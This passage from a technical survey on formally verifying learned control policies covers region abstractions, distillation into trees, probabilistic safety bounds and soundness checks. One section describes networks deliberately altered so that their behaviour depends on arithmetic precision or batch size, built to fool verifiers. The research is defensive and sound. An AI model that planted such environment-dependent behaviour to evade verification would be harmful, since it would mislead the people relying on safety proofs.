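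The paper claims the same for several relations at once, but its construction checks each relation separately. A box can contain points where y = x and others where y = x + 1, although no point satisfies both. The test could then report a crossing that does not exist, but it would never miss a real one, so proofs of safety remain sound.

For "or" conditions, each relation also gets an extra variable, and setting it to 0 marks the relation as true. One penalty applies if a relation marked as true is false, and another applies if none of the alternatives in an "or" condition is marked as true. This avoids a separate query for every combination of alternatives.

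With applicability filtering, every unavailable action also gets a penalty, which can cause a false result when no other action is available. Suppose the verifier tests "go" from low to high. At x = 0, "back" is unavailable, so its score drops from 0 to −8, and "go" cannot reach the high region, so its score drops from 1 to −7. "Go" then has the higher score and appears to make the crossing. The encoding prevents this by adding a dummy action that is always available and scores −4, the lowest total possible without a penalty.

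The experiments used ensembles of 5 to 30 trees trained to imitate neural policies. Besides Blocksworld and Transport, the problems included Beluga, which is a logistics task based on an application at Airbus, and Turtlebot, which involves a robot with real-valued distance sensors. The time and memory limits were unchanged.

Veritas was at least ten times as fast as both Z3 and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. The ensembles were faster to verify than the networks they imitated in all but one case, often by orders of magnitude. Some proofs took seconds for the ensemble, while verification of the network timed out after 12 hours. The ensembles also performed their tasks about as well as the networks, except in some Beluga cases. Veritas did better than nuXmv's methods in Blocksworld and most of Transport, but with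 filtering, some of nuXmv's methods were faster in Beluga and in a version of Transport with an extra input.

The paper leaves out the 8-puzzle because the neural policies from the earlier experiments never reached its goal. The earlier Transport policies never reached their goal either. The 8-puzzle safety proofs in previous sections therefore apply to policies that never solved the puzzle.

### Branches and joins in programs

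A hand-written policy can contain variables, branches and loops, so its choices may depend on a long calculation. One way to analyse it is symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, follows each path separately and records the conditions that lead to it. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the technique to ReLU networks by translating them into programs. Each ReLU becomes an if-statement, so each path corresponds to one on/off combination of ReLUs.

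Programs have the same problem as networks, since k if-statements in a row can produce 2ᵏ paths. Cousot and Cousot's abstract interpretation avoids this by joining the two branches after each if-statement into one description that covers the results of both. The amount of computation then grows with the length of the program instead of the number of paths, but the join loses information.

Suppose the running policy is part of a program that sets a variable step to 3 if x < 2 and to −1 otherwise, then adds step to x. The analysis starts from the low region, 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.

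| method | x and step before the addition | x afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| one path at a time | x in [0, 1] with step 3, or x = 2 with step −1 | [3, 4] or 1 |
| join before the addition | x in [0, 2], step in [−1, 3] | [−1, 5] |
| join after the addition | the same as one path at a time | [1, 4] |

If states from 5 upwards were unsafe, the early join would cause a false alarm by combining x = 2 with step = 3. The analysis can avoid this by keeping the branches separate for longer or by using descriptions that relate x to step.

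### Loops and widening

A loop can have an unlimited number of paths. Like a bounded checker, symbolic execution normally stops at a fixed depth, so it cannot prove that longer runs are safe. Abstract interpretation instead looks for an inductive invariant of the loop.

If a counter n starts at 0 and increases by 1 while n < 5, repeated joins give the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1] and so on up to [0, 5]. This takes five passes, but a limit of a million would take a million passes, and without a limit the process would never end. Widening speeds this up by moving any bound that is still growing straight to infinity.

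| step | interval for n |
|---|---|
| before the first pass | [0, 0] |
| after one pass, joined with the start | [0, 1] |
| widen, because the upper bound grew | [0, ∞) |
| apply the loop guard n < 5 | [0, 4] |
| add 1 | [1, 5] |
| join with the start | [0, 5] |

The interval [0, ∞) is an invariant, since another pass produces nothing outside it. Running the loop body once more from an invariant gives another invariant that is at least as tight, and here the guard lowers the upper bound to 5. This second stage is called narrowing. The loop ends only when n ≥ 5, so with the new upper bound, n is exactly 5 afterwards.

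The result of narrowing depends on how the guard is written. If the guard were n ≠ 5, it would remove a single point from the middle of [0, ∞). An interval cannot represent that gap, so the upper bound would stay infinite. A common remedy is to widen to the next constant in the program. The first widening then gives [0, 5], the guard removes the end point to leave [0, 4], and adding 1 gives [1, 5]. Therefore, [0, 5] is an invariant.

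The control system is a loop in which the policy picks an action, the state changes, and the policy picks again, so the same analysis can prove the running policy safe. In the starting interval [0, 2], "go" leads from [0, 1] to [3, 4] and "back" leads from 2 to 1, so joining these results with the start gives [0, 4]. A second pass adds no states, so [0, 4] is an invariant. It contains exactly the states the policy can reach from low, and the analysis computes it without predicates.

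Widening after the first pass would have made this proof fail. The upper bound grows from 2 to 4, so widening would raise it to infinity, or to 10 if the analysis uses the variable's range. "Back" has no guard that limits x from above, so narrowing could not lower the bound enough to exclude the high region. Waiting one more pass before widening avoids this problem, as does widening to 6, the largest safe value.

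### Programs that call a network

Many controllers combine a program with a neural network, where the program controls when the network is called and how its output is used. The analysis can treat each call as a single instruction. At the call, it passes the current bounds on the network's inputs to a network verifier, which returns the actions the network might output.

The surrounding program can make the network easier to verify. The example network was unsafe when x could be any real number, because it picks "go" between 4.2 and 4.8. A program could instead pick "back" whenever x ≥ 4 and call the network only below 4. Below 4, the network picks "go" only when x < 1.4, which leads to a state below 4.4. The combined policy therefore never reaches the high region from low or middle, even with real-valued states.

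*Vehicle* (2022) describes a tool that uses this division of labour in larger proofs. The user writes a property of the network in a specification language. The tool translates it into queries for Marabou, then into code for Agda, an interactive theorem prover. A proof about the whole system can use the property while treating the network as a black box. The network stays in its own file, so Agda does not have to process its weights.

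### Verifying a tree in place of a network

Trees are easier to verify than networks, so some researchers train a tree to imitate a network, which is called distillation, and verify the tree instead. An early example is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Pong, extracted a tree from it, and verified properties of the tree within seconds.

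The usual measure is fidelity, the share of test states where the tree and the network pick the same action. High fidelity does not make a proof about the tree hold for the network, because a single disagreement can make the network unsafe. The running example shows this when x is a real number. The tree "if x < 2, go, otherwise back" is safe from low, because its "go" leads only to states below 5 and "back" never leads upwards. The network goes from 1.3 to 4.3, where it disagrees with the tree, and then to 7.3. Yet fidelity measured at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 would be 100%.

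The same thing happened in the Turtlebot experiments, where one of the networks was unsafe but the ensembles trained to imitate it were safe, because they turned at the last step instead of driving into the wall. The paper calls this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference. Applying the ensembles' safety proofs to the network would have wrongly certified it as safe.

A distilled tree can also succeed at a task while behaving differently from the original network. In a control task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps each, but it rapidly switched the direction of its force, while the network acted smoothly. A property such as a limit on how often the force reverses could therefore hold for one policy and fail for the other.

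Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled into decision trees the policies of drone teams that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. With five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. Fidelity was 78.2% with the raw observations alone, so Farooq and Iqbal added features such as the distance to the nearest target. A test on such a distance no longer divides the positions into boxes, but a model checker can still handle the test because the grid is finite.

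They then simulated the networks to check whether the trees' results carried over.

| property | trees, model checker | networks, 10,000 simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|
| some drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| a drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| the team reaches all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The close match on safety is evidence about the networks, but it comes from simulation and covers only the tested distribution of starting positions. Even the results for the trees are estimates, because the model checker used a statistical model of how the neighbouring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their figures are upper bounds, but they wrongly claim that for seven drones, the collision risk would stay below their 1% limit even with this model's worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points, which alone exceeds the limit.

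They also give a formal bound on how much the tree and the network can differ. If the two disagree with probability ε at each step, they disagree somewhere in an episode of H steps with probability at most Hε. Both produce the same run until they first disagree, so the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, which gives no information because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the bound on the network's collision probability below 1% would require a disagreement rate of at most 0.0035%, or about one decision in 29,000.

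A proof about the tree therefore applies to the deployed system if the tree itself is deployed, or if the verifier accounts for every disagreement between the tree and the network that could matter. The verifier can do this by checking that the network picks the leaf's action everywhere in each leaf's box. Where the check fails, it adds edges to the region graph for the network's other possible actions.

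The verifier only has to check the states the tree can reach. If the network chooses the same action as the tree at all of them, both policies produce the same runs from the start region. In the integer version of the running example, the tree reaches 0 to 4 from low and the network matches it at all five states, so the proof also holds for the network. With real numbers, the tree also reaches 4.3, where the check fails. These checks are network queries, so they bring back some of the computation that distillation was meant to avoid.

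When the original policy is a tree ensemble, a smaller model can sometimes reproduce it exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes how to build a single tree that matches the ensemble's prediction on every input, although finding the smallest such tree is NP-hard. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) describes a method that removes trees from an ensemble and searches for a region where the old and new predictions differ. If the method finds one, it requires the predictions to match at a point from that region and prunes again. The number of regions is finite, so the process ends with a smaller ensemble that agrees with the original everywhere, and any proof about one holds for the other.

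## Bounding the probability of reaching a region

A region graph records a crossing that happens once in a billion runs the same way as one that happens every time. For systems with random disturbances, this can make every policy look unsafe. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, give the example of aircraft collision avoidance. Once a model allows a realistic range of accelerations, some sequence of them probably leads to a collision, however good the policy is. The verifier can instead compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

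### Merged states become choices

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a set of states, each with one or more actions. Each action assigns a probability to every possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action.

A fixed policy leaves one action per state. The probability P of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is then 1 if the state s is already unsafe, and 0 if it is safe and k = 0. Otherwise it is

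Pₖ(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) · Pₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and T gives their probabilities.

Suppose "back" in the running example subtracts 1 as usual with probability 0.9 and adds 3 with probability 0.1. "Go" always has its usual effect, and a run stops when it reaches the high region.

| start | within 1 step | within 2 steps | within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
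| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 |

With no limit on the number of steps, every entry would be 1, because the policy keeps taking the same risk until the system enters the high region. A bound on the probability therefore often needs a time limit to be informative.

Knowing only that the system is in the middle region is not enough to determine which row applies. From 3, "back" leads to low with probability 0.9 and to middle with probability 0.1. From 4, 5 or 6, it leads to middle with probability 0.9 and to high with probability 0.1. The verifier treats these two possibilities as a choice, so the regions form an MDP even though the policy leaves no choice of action.

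The real state always matches one of the options, so the true probability lies between the smallest and largest values over all the options. By induction, this holds for any number of steps. A region with both safe and unsafe states must count as unsafe when the verifier computes the maximum and as safe when it computes the minimum.

For three steps from low, the maximum is 0.19 and the minimum is 0, while the true values range from 0.01 to 0.109. The maximum comes from the case where "go" leads to middle and the system then has two chances to slip into high, each with probability 0.1, because it stays in middle if it doesn't slip the first time. This gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. No real run has both chances. From 1 the system goes to 4, and if it doesn't slip there it moves to 3, where a slip leads only to 6.

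Splitting regions tightens the bounds. If the policy may take either of two actions in a region, with failure probabilities 0.1 and 0.01, the region's upper bound is 0.1. If the verifier splits the region so that the policy can take only the second action in one half, the bound for that half falls to 0.01.

### Cells with several possible actions

Katz and colleagues divide the state space into boxes called cells and use a neural network verifier to list the actions the policy might pick in each cell. They then compute

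P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(a) of P(c′).

Here A(c) is the list of actions for cell c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ(a) contains every cell that outcome i of action a might reach from c. Cells that overlap the unsafe region have value 1.

The outer maximum allows for uncertainty about the action, and the inner one for uncertainty about where the action leads. For example, if one outcome could reach cells with bounds of 0.03 and 0.13, the formula assigns all of that outcome's probability to the cell with 0.13. It makes this choice separately for each outcome, even if no single state in the cell produces all the worst outcomes.

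To build the cells, the method starts with one box and splits any cell that has several possible actions, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier on a cell, it runs the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, it splits the cell without calling the verifier. On the full aircraft problem, this took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 for a version that always called the verifier and split every dimension, and an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

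The policies choose among nine climb and descent instructions, using a separate network for each previous instruction. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units and takes four inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and within 100 feet vertically.

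Katz and colleagues first fixed the other aircraft's descent at 90 feet per second. The table gives the largest bound over all cells 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. During the calculation, the method also split cells whose possible next cells had very different bounds.

| when the method split further | cells | seconds | bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 340,000 | 157 | 1 |
| next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1 |
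| by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| by more than 0.005, or actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Most of the remaining error therefore came from uncertainty about the next cell. Splitting the cells further to separate actions took four times as long and lowered the bound only slightly, possibly because the initial cells already followed the policy's decision boundaries.

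For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, both aircraft were descending fast and the other aircraft was about 660 feet below. The result depends on a deliberately pessimistic model of the aircraft. After a climb or descent instruction, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time, and the other aircraft does not try to avoid a collision. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to work for policies that take images as input.

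### Policies that choose at random

Some trained policies choose actions at random, with probabilities the network computes by applying softmax to its scores. These probabilities can vary a lot within a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this with an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities.

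Suppose that in some region the policy picks one action with a probability in [0.3, 0.6] and the other with a probability in [0.4, 0.7]. If the first action fails with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0, the worst-case failure probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the second action instead failed with probability 0.1, the worst case would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. The probabilities of picking the two actions must add up to 1, so the bound can't use the upper end of both ranges, which would give 0.19.

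Bacci and Parker's proof that the result is an upper bound uses the upper end of every range at once, which an interval MDP does not allow. Their theorem still holds because the policy's actual probabilities at the real state lie within the ranges and add up to 1, so the maximum is at least as large as the value those probabilities give.

One natural candidate for a lower bound takes the smallest probabilities within the ranges but the largest value over the pieces of a region. This bound is not always valid, because the piece with the largest value may not contain the real state.

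Bacci and Parker find the ranges by bounding each action's score with a mixed-integer program. The upper bound on an action's probability combines its highest score with the lowest scores of the others. As with fixed choices, bounding the scores separately ignores how they vary together. If the running example's network chose at random for x between 5 and 6, separate bounds would give an upper bound of 0.69 on the probability of "go". Bounding the difference between the scores lowers this to 0.45.

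The regions are template polyhedra, which have flat sides whose directions the user fixes in advance. Boxes are the simplest case, and octagons add diagonal sides. The method splits a region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within a piece. To decide where to cut, it samples 1,000 states and looks for the boundary that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The samples only guide the splitting, so they don't affect soundness.

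Bacci and Parker tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The table gives some of their bounds. "Merging" means replacing a new region with an earlier one that contains it, which makes the model smaller but less precise.

| problem | steps | shape | merging | bound | minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bouncing ball, larger start region | 20 | boxes | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| bouncing ball, larger start region | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
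| cruise control | 7 | boxes | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| inverted pendulum | 6 | boxes | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

For the ball, the method proved either complete safety or almost nothing, depending on the shape. More general polyhedra, with directions chosen to fit the policy's decision boundaries, gave a worse bound on cruise control, 0.47 under merging. The step counts were typically the largest the method could handle in three hours.

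*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the network on the regions themselves. One evaluation then gives the action probabilities for a whole region, so there is no need to bound the network over it. The paper reports tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method, but the approach requires training a new policy.

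### Refining a probability bound

The 2026 version of policy predicate abstraction, by Vinzent and colleagues, still uses integer states and deterministic policies, but each operator now has several random outcomes. The method has no step limit and assumes the worst operator when an action has several.

An edge in the region graph now leads to a combination of regions, one for each outcome. The one-step test requires a single state that produces the whole combination. From the middle region, "back" can lead to low with probability 0.9 and middle with 0.1, or to middle with 0.9 and high with 0.1. It can't lead to low with 0.9 and high with 0.1, because no single state has both of those outcomes. Vinzent and colleagues found that these tests took little longer than the tests without probabilities.

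Refinement is harder, because one path is no longer enough to show that a policy is unsafe. The verifier collects paths from the region graph, the most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the limit that the user set. If the dynamics or the policy rule out one of the paths, it adds predicates as in the earlier refinement loop. Two further errors can occur because the paths must share a start state:

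- The dynamics allow every path, but no single start state allows enough of them to exceed the limit.
- The policy follows every path, but not all from the same start state.

In both cases, the verifier splits the start region to separate the different start states. Suppose the limit is 0.15 and two paths each have probability 0.1, but one starts only at x = 0 and the other only at x = 2. Their total of 0.2 exceeds the limit, but the probability from either start state is only 0.1. The verifier adds the predicate x ≤ 0 to separate the two start states.

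The example with slips illustrates the loop, using a limit of 0.15 over three steps from low. The first graph gives 0.19, the sum of the probabilities of two paths, "go" then a slip (0.1) and "go", "back", then a slip (0.09).

| round | problem | predicates added | largest bound from low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the longer path needs "go" at 2, where the policy picks "back" | x ≥ 2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | the dynamics do not allow the longer path from 0 or 1 | x ≥ 4 and x ≥ 5 | 0.19 |
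| 3 | none | – | 0.109 |

The bounds are now 0.1 for {0, 1} and 0.109 for {2}. Both are exact and below the limit.

The check for a common start state under the policy covers only one selection of paths, so it can miss a real violation, in which case the verifier refines further. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the refinement loop still always ends with a correct verdict, for the same reason as in the case without probabilities.

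The tool can also search for the probability itself. It starts with the bounds 0 and 1, lowers the limit when it proves the policy safe, and raises it when it finds a violation. The default search stops once the bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

Vinzent and colleagues changed the earlier benchmarks so that chance affects safety. Blocks can fall onto the table, which must not hold too many. Tiles can slip into forbidden positions, and a truck that loads more than one package can drop one. The search finished for 16 of 32 policies within the usual time and memory limits. Ten of these policies failed with a probability of at least 0.95 from their worst start state. The table of results lists the other six.

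| problem and units per layer | bounds on the failure probability | seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs, 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 4 blocks, with costs, 16 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 |
| 4 blocks, with costs, 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 |

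Of the 16 unfinished searches, five narrowed the gap to less than 0.3, but in the other 11, including all four Transport policies, the upper bound never fell below 1. The lowest upper bound in any of the 32 cases was 0.19, so the method has not yet proved that failures are rare for any of these policies. The lower bounds show that many of the policies fail often.

The verifier had to collect more than 10,000 paths in eight cases, and it ran out of time or memory in six of them. Vinzent and colleagues suggest storing the paths in a more compact form.

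They also encoded the policies for five general probabilistic model checkers: Storm, ePMC, Modest, PRISM and PET. The only run that finished was Storm's on a six-block problem, which took 180 seconds, more than twice as long as the new method. None of these tools has special support for neural networks, and some could handle only a rounded version of the network, so the comparison mainly shows that a direct encoding doesn't work.

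### Estimates from simulation

Simulation is a much simpler way to estimate a failure probability. The verifier runs the policy many times from random start states and counts the failures. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the standard formula for the number of runs,

n = ⌈ln(2/α) / (2δ²)⌉,

which ensures that the estimate is within δ of the true value with confidence 1 − α. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs. The number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, and the verifier needs no access to the network's weights.

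The formula gives a wider interval than necessary when failures are rare. With 1,000 runs, the margin is 0.043 on either side of the estimate. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that it always lies inside the formula's interval. If none of the 1,000 runs fails, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.0037. Even so, showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

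Unlike the bounds above, these results can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. A 95% method can give a wrong interval in up to one case in 20. The estimate also applies only to the distribution of start states in the simulation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that such guarantees need not account for the worst case. In the example with slips, the average failure probability over three steps from low is 0.073 if all three start states are equally likely, but from state 2 it is 0.109. If state 2 were one start state among a million, simulated runs would probably never start there.

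Katz and colleagues used both methods, running 1,000 simulations from various points to judge how loose their bounds were. The simulated probabilities followed the same pattern as the bounds but were lower, as expected if the bounds are sound and fairly tight.

Some tools combine the two by learning an interval MDP from data. *DARSY* (2026) describes one that constructs a policy for a system with unknown dynamics. With probability at least 1 − β, where the user chooses β, all the learned ranges contain the true transition probabilities. The tool then computes a lower bound on the probability that the policy completes its task, assuming the worst case within those ranges. Because the ranges come from samples, the bound holds only with confidence 1 − β.

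## Checking that a claimed proof holds

Anyone can easily check a claim that a policy is unsafe by replaying the witness, but a claim that it is safe usually comes with nothing to replay. A safety claim can be wrong because of an error in the arithmetic, the solver, the encoding, the model or the property, and each kind of error shows up differently.

The verdict "sat" can be misread because its meaning varies between sources. In VNN-COMP, the specification describes a counterexample, so "sat" means that the tool found a violation and "unsat" means that it proved the property. Mazouni and colleagues instead use "SAT" for a policy that satisfies its specification.

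Some tools also return "unsat" without a proof. SobolBox, an entrant in 2026, samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs, and returns "unsat" if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues still counted 204 of them as solved, because a tool loses points for a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the image generators, the two leading tools each found 12 violations. SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties, probably for returning "unsat" on the other two.

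### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits. It rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

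Rounding can cause two errors. The first is in the verifier, which may round an upper bound down and so exclude a value the network can produce. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. A verifier can avoid this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

The second error remains even then, because the bounds describe the exact network instead of the deployed one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, altered an image classifier so that its behaviour depended on numerical details of the environment it ran in. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 98.11% on a GPU when it received ten images at a time and 0.11% when it received one.

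They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks. A verifier passed a test if it certified none of 100 images.

| what the network's behaviour depended on | configurations that passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| number of digits | 0 |
| order of operations, easiest test | 10 |
| order of operations, harder test | 4 |
| order of operations, hardest test | 0 |

In the hardest test, the bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments they tried, although other orders of operations would trigger it. They attribute the four passes in the harder test to luck.

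These networks were built to deceive, so the results do not show that ordinary policies fail this way. An ordinary policy is protected if the proof leaves a large enough margin. In the running example, "back" leads by at least 0.2 at every state in the middle region, while 64-bit rounding changes d by less than 10⁻¹⁴. A verifier can ensure such a margin by proving that d is at most −m, where m is larger than any rounding error in the deployed calculation.

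Szász and colleagues also show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier computes them with the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the network. If that order varies from run to run, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

Rounding affects counterexamples too. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the specification by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that gave the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

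### Bugs in the verifier

A false proof can go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every property for a set of image classifiers called vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on cases with known answers. It contains 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong standard searches fail to find. Any claimed proof in these cases is false. The table gives the results with a limit of 100 seconds per case. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, it covers the versions that split on units.

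| verifier | false proofs | where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | two networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | the same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one tanh network and two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows in a pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. When a network broke this assumption, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

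None of the tools gave a false proof for the plain ReLU networks in the benchmark, which are closest to the planning policies in earlier sections. But this is weak evidence of soundness, because a tool that never returns an answer also gives no false proofs. PyRAT neither proved nor refuted any of the planted cases it could handle.

The competition's error counts are also hard to interpret. In 2026 the organisers recorded incorrect results for eight of 13 tools, including 955 for Agate. Agate's developer traced its poor score partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, so true violations counted as errors. Such a fault is much less dangerous than a false proof.

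### Errors in the encoding

Even if the solver is correct, the query it is given can be wrong. One common mistake is to use a strict inequality when the deployed policy can pick an action that only ties for the top score.

Suppose an engineer rounds the running example's constants to the nearest 0.5 to save memory, so that 1.2 becomes 1. The policy's scores now tie at 4 and 5, where d = 0. The one-step test for "go" from middle to high requires d > 0, so it finds no solution and rules out the crossing. If the deployed code breaks ties by taking the first action in its list, and "go" comes first, the system moves 1→4→7 and becomes unsafe. If the query had used d ≥ 0, the solver would have returned 4 or 5.

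Random simulation may never produce a tie, especially with real-valued states. A better check is to use the solver to find a state where two scores are equal, then run the deployed code on that state.

The file that describes the property can cause similar trouble. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so each tool came with its own parser and accepted slightly different files. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

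Leaving out applicability filtering can also produce a false proof, as with the 8-puzzle policy that was safe only because it got stuck. This error becomes visible when the deployed policy keeps moving from a state where the model's run has ended.

### Gaps in the model

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model allows everything the system can do. In the running example, where all runs start in the low region, small omissions from the model are enough to break the safety proof.

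| what the model leaves out | real run | consequence |
|---|---|---|
| x can be any real number | 1.3→4.3→7.3 | reaches the high region |
| "back" sometimes adds 3 | 1→4→7 | reaches the high region |
| after the first step, the policy acts on the previous state | 1→4→7 | reaches the high region |
| the sensor can be wrong by 1 | 2→5 | leaves {0, …, 4} but never reaches the high region |

In the third row, the delayed policy is at 4 but still acts on the reading taken at 1, so it picks "go" again. To include the delay, the verifier can treat the current and previous positions together as the state. In the last row, the sensor reads 2 as 1. To include this error, the verifier can give the network x + e instead of x and let e take any value from −1 to 1. The motion between time samples, covered earlier, needs a separate bound.

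For sensor error, the result depends heavily on the range of error assumed. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

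Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value for each state and time. For a fixed controller, the value is the smallest distance to the unsafe region along the worst possible run, counted as negative inside the region. The state is safe if the value is positive. The method works backwards from the final time, using the sensor errors and disturbances that lower the value most at each state.

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. The aircraft's starting state was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors, but unsafe with bounds that covered 99.7%. Changing the two constants in the steering formula made the aircraft safe at 99.7%. The proof at 99.68% does not cover runs that include the largest 0.32% of errors, and the network may make different errors on images from a real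 camera. The calculation uses a grid of about a million points, so its numerical error also needs checking.

### Proofs about nothing

A proof is vacuous if the property holds only because there is nothing to check. Suppose someone mistypes the start condition in the running example as "x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3". No state satisfies it, so no run starts, and a verifier will correctly report that every policy is safe. The same happens if the unsafe condition is x ≥ 11, since x never exceeds 10. A guard mistyped as x ≤ −7 would make "go" unavailable everywhere, which would remove every dangerous step.

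To rule this out, the reader can ask the solver for a start state, an unsafe state, and a start state from which the policy can take a step. The first two queries don't involve the network. The third also detects a policy that gets stuck immediately.

### Simulate the deployed policy

The first check on the whole result is to run the deployed code, on the deployed hardware, from many start states. The reader should look for unsafe states and also confirm that every sampled state lies inside the set the verifier computed for that step. Suppose a tool reports that x lies between 1 and 3 after one step from low, but a run from x = 1 reaches x = 4 in one step. That state may be safe, but reaching it proves that the computed set is wrong, so the safety proof can't be trusted.

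ACT, another entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, makes the same comparison inside the network. It checks whether values from sampled runs fall within the bounds it computed, which can reveal a bug before it affects a verdict.

Simulation can miss rare violations, even with many runs. In a second study, Lin and colleagues considered a rover that drives in the dark, with position and heading errors that grow over time. They simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, with random errors. The estimated unsafe region stopped changing within the first tenth of the runs, yet it missed many states from which the worst-case errors lead to a collision.

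Random errors rarely combine in the worst way. If a collision needs ten readings in a row to fall in the worst tenth of their range, independent random errors will produce it about once in ten billion runs. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench are instead hard to find because they lie very close to the network's decision boundary. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance was less than 0.001, for inputs between −1 and 1.

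### Plant a crossing

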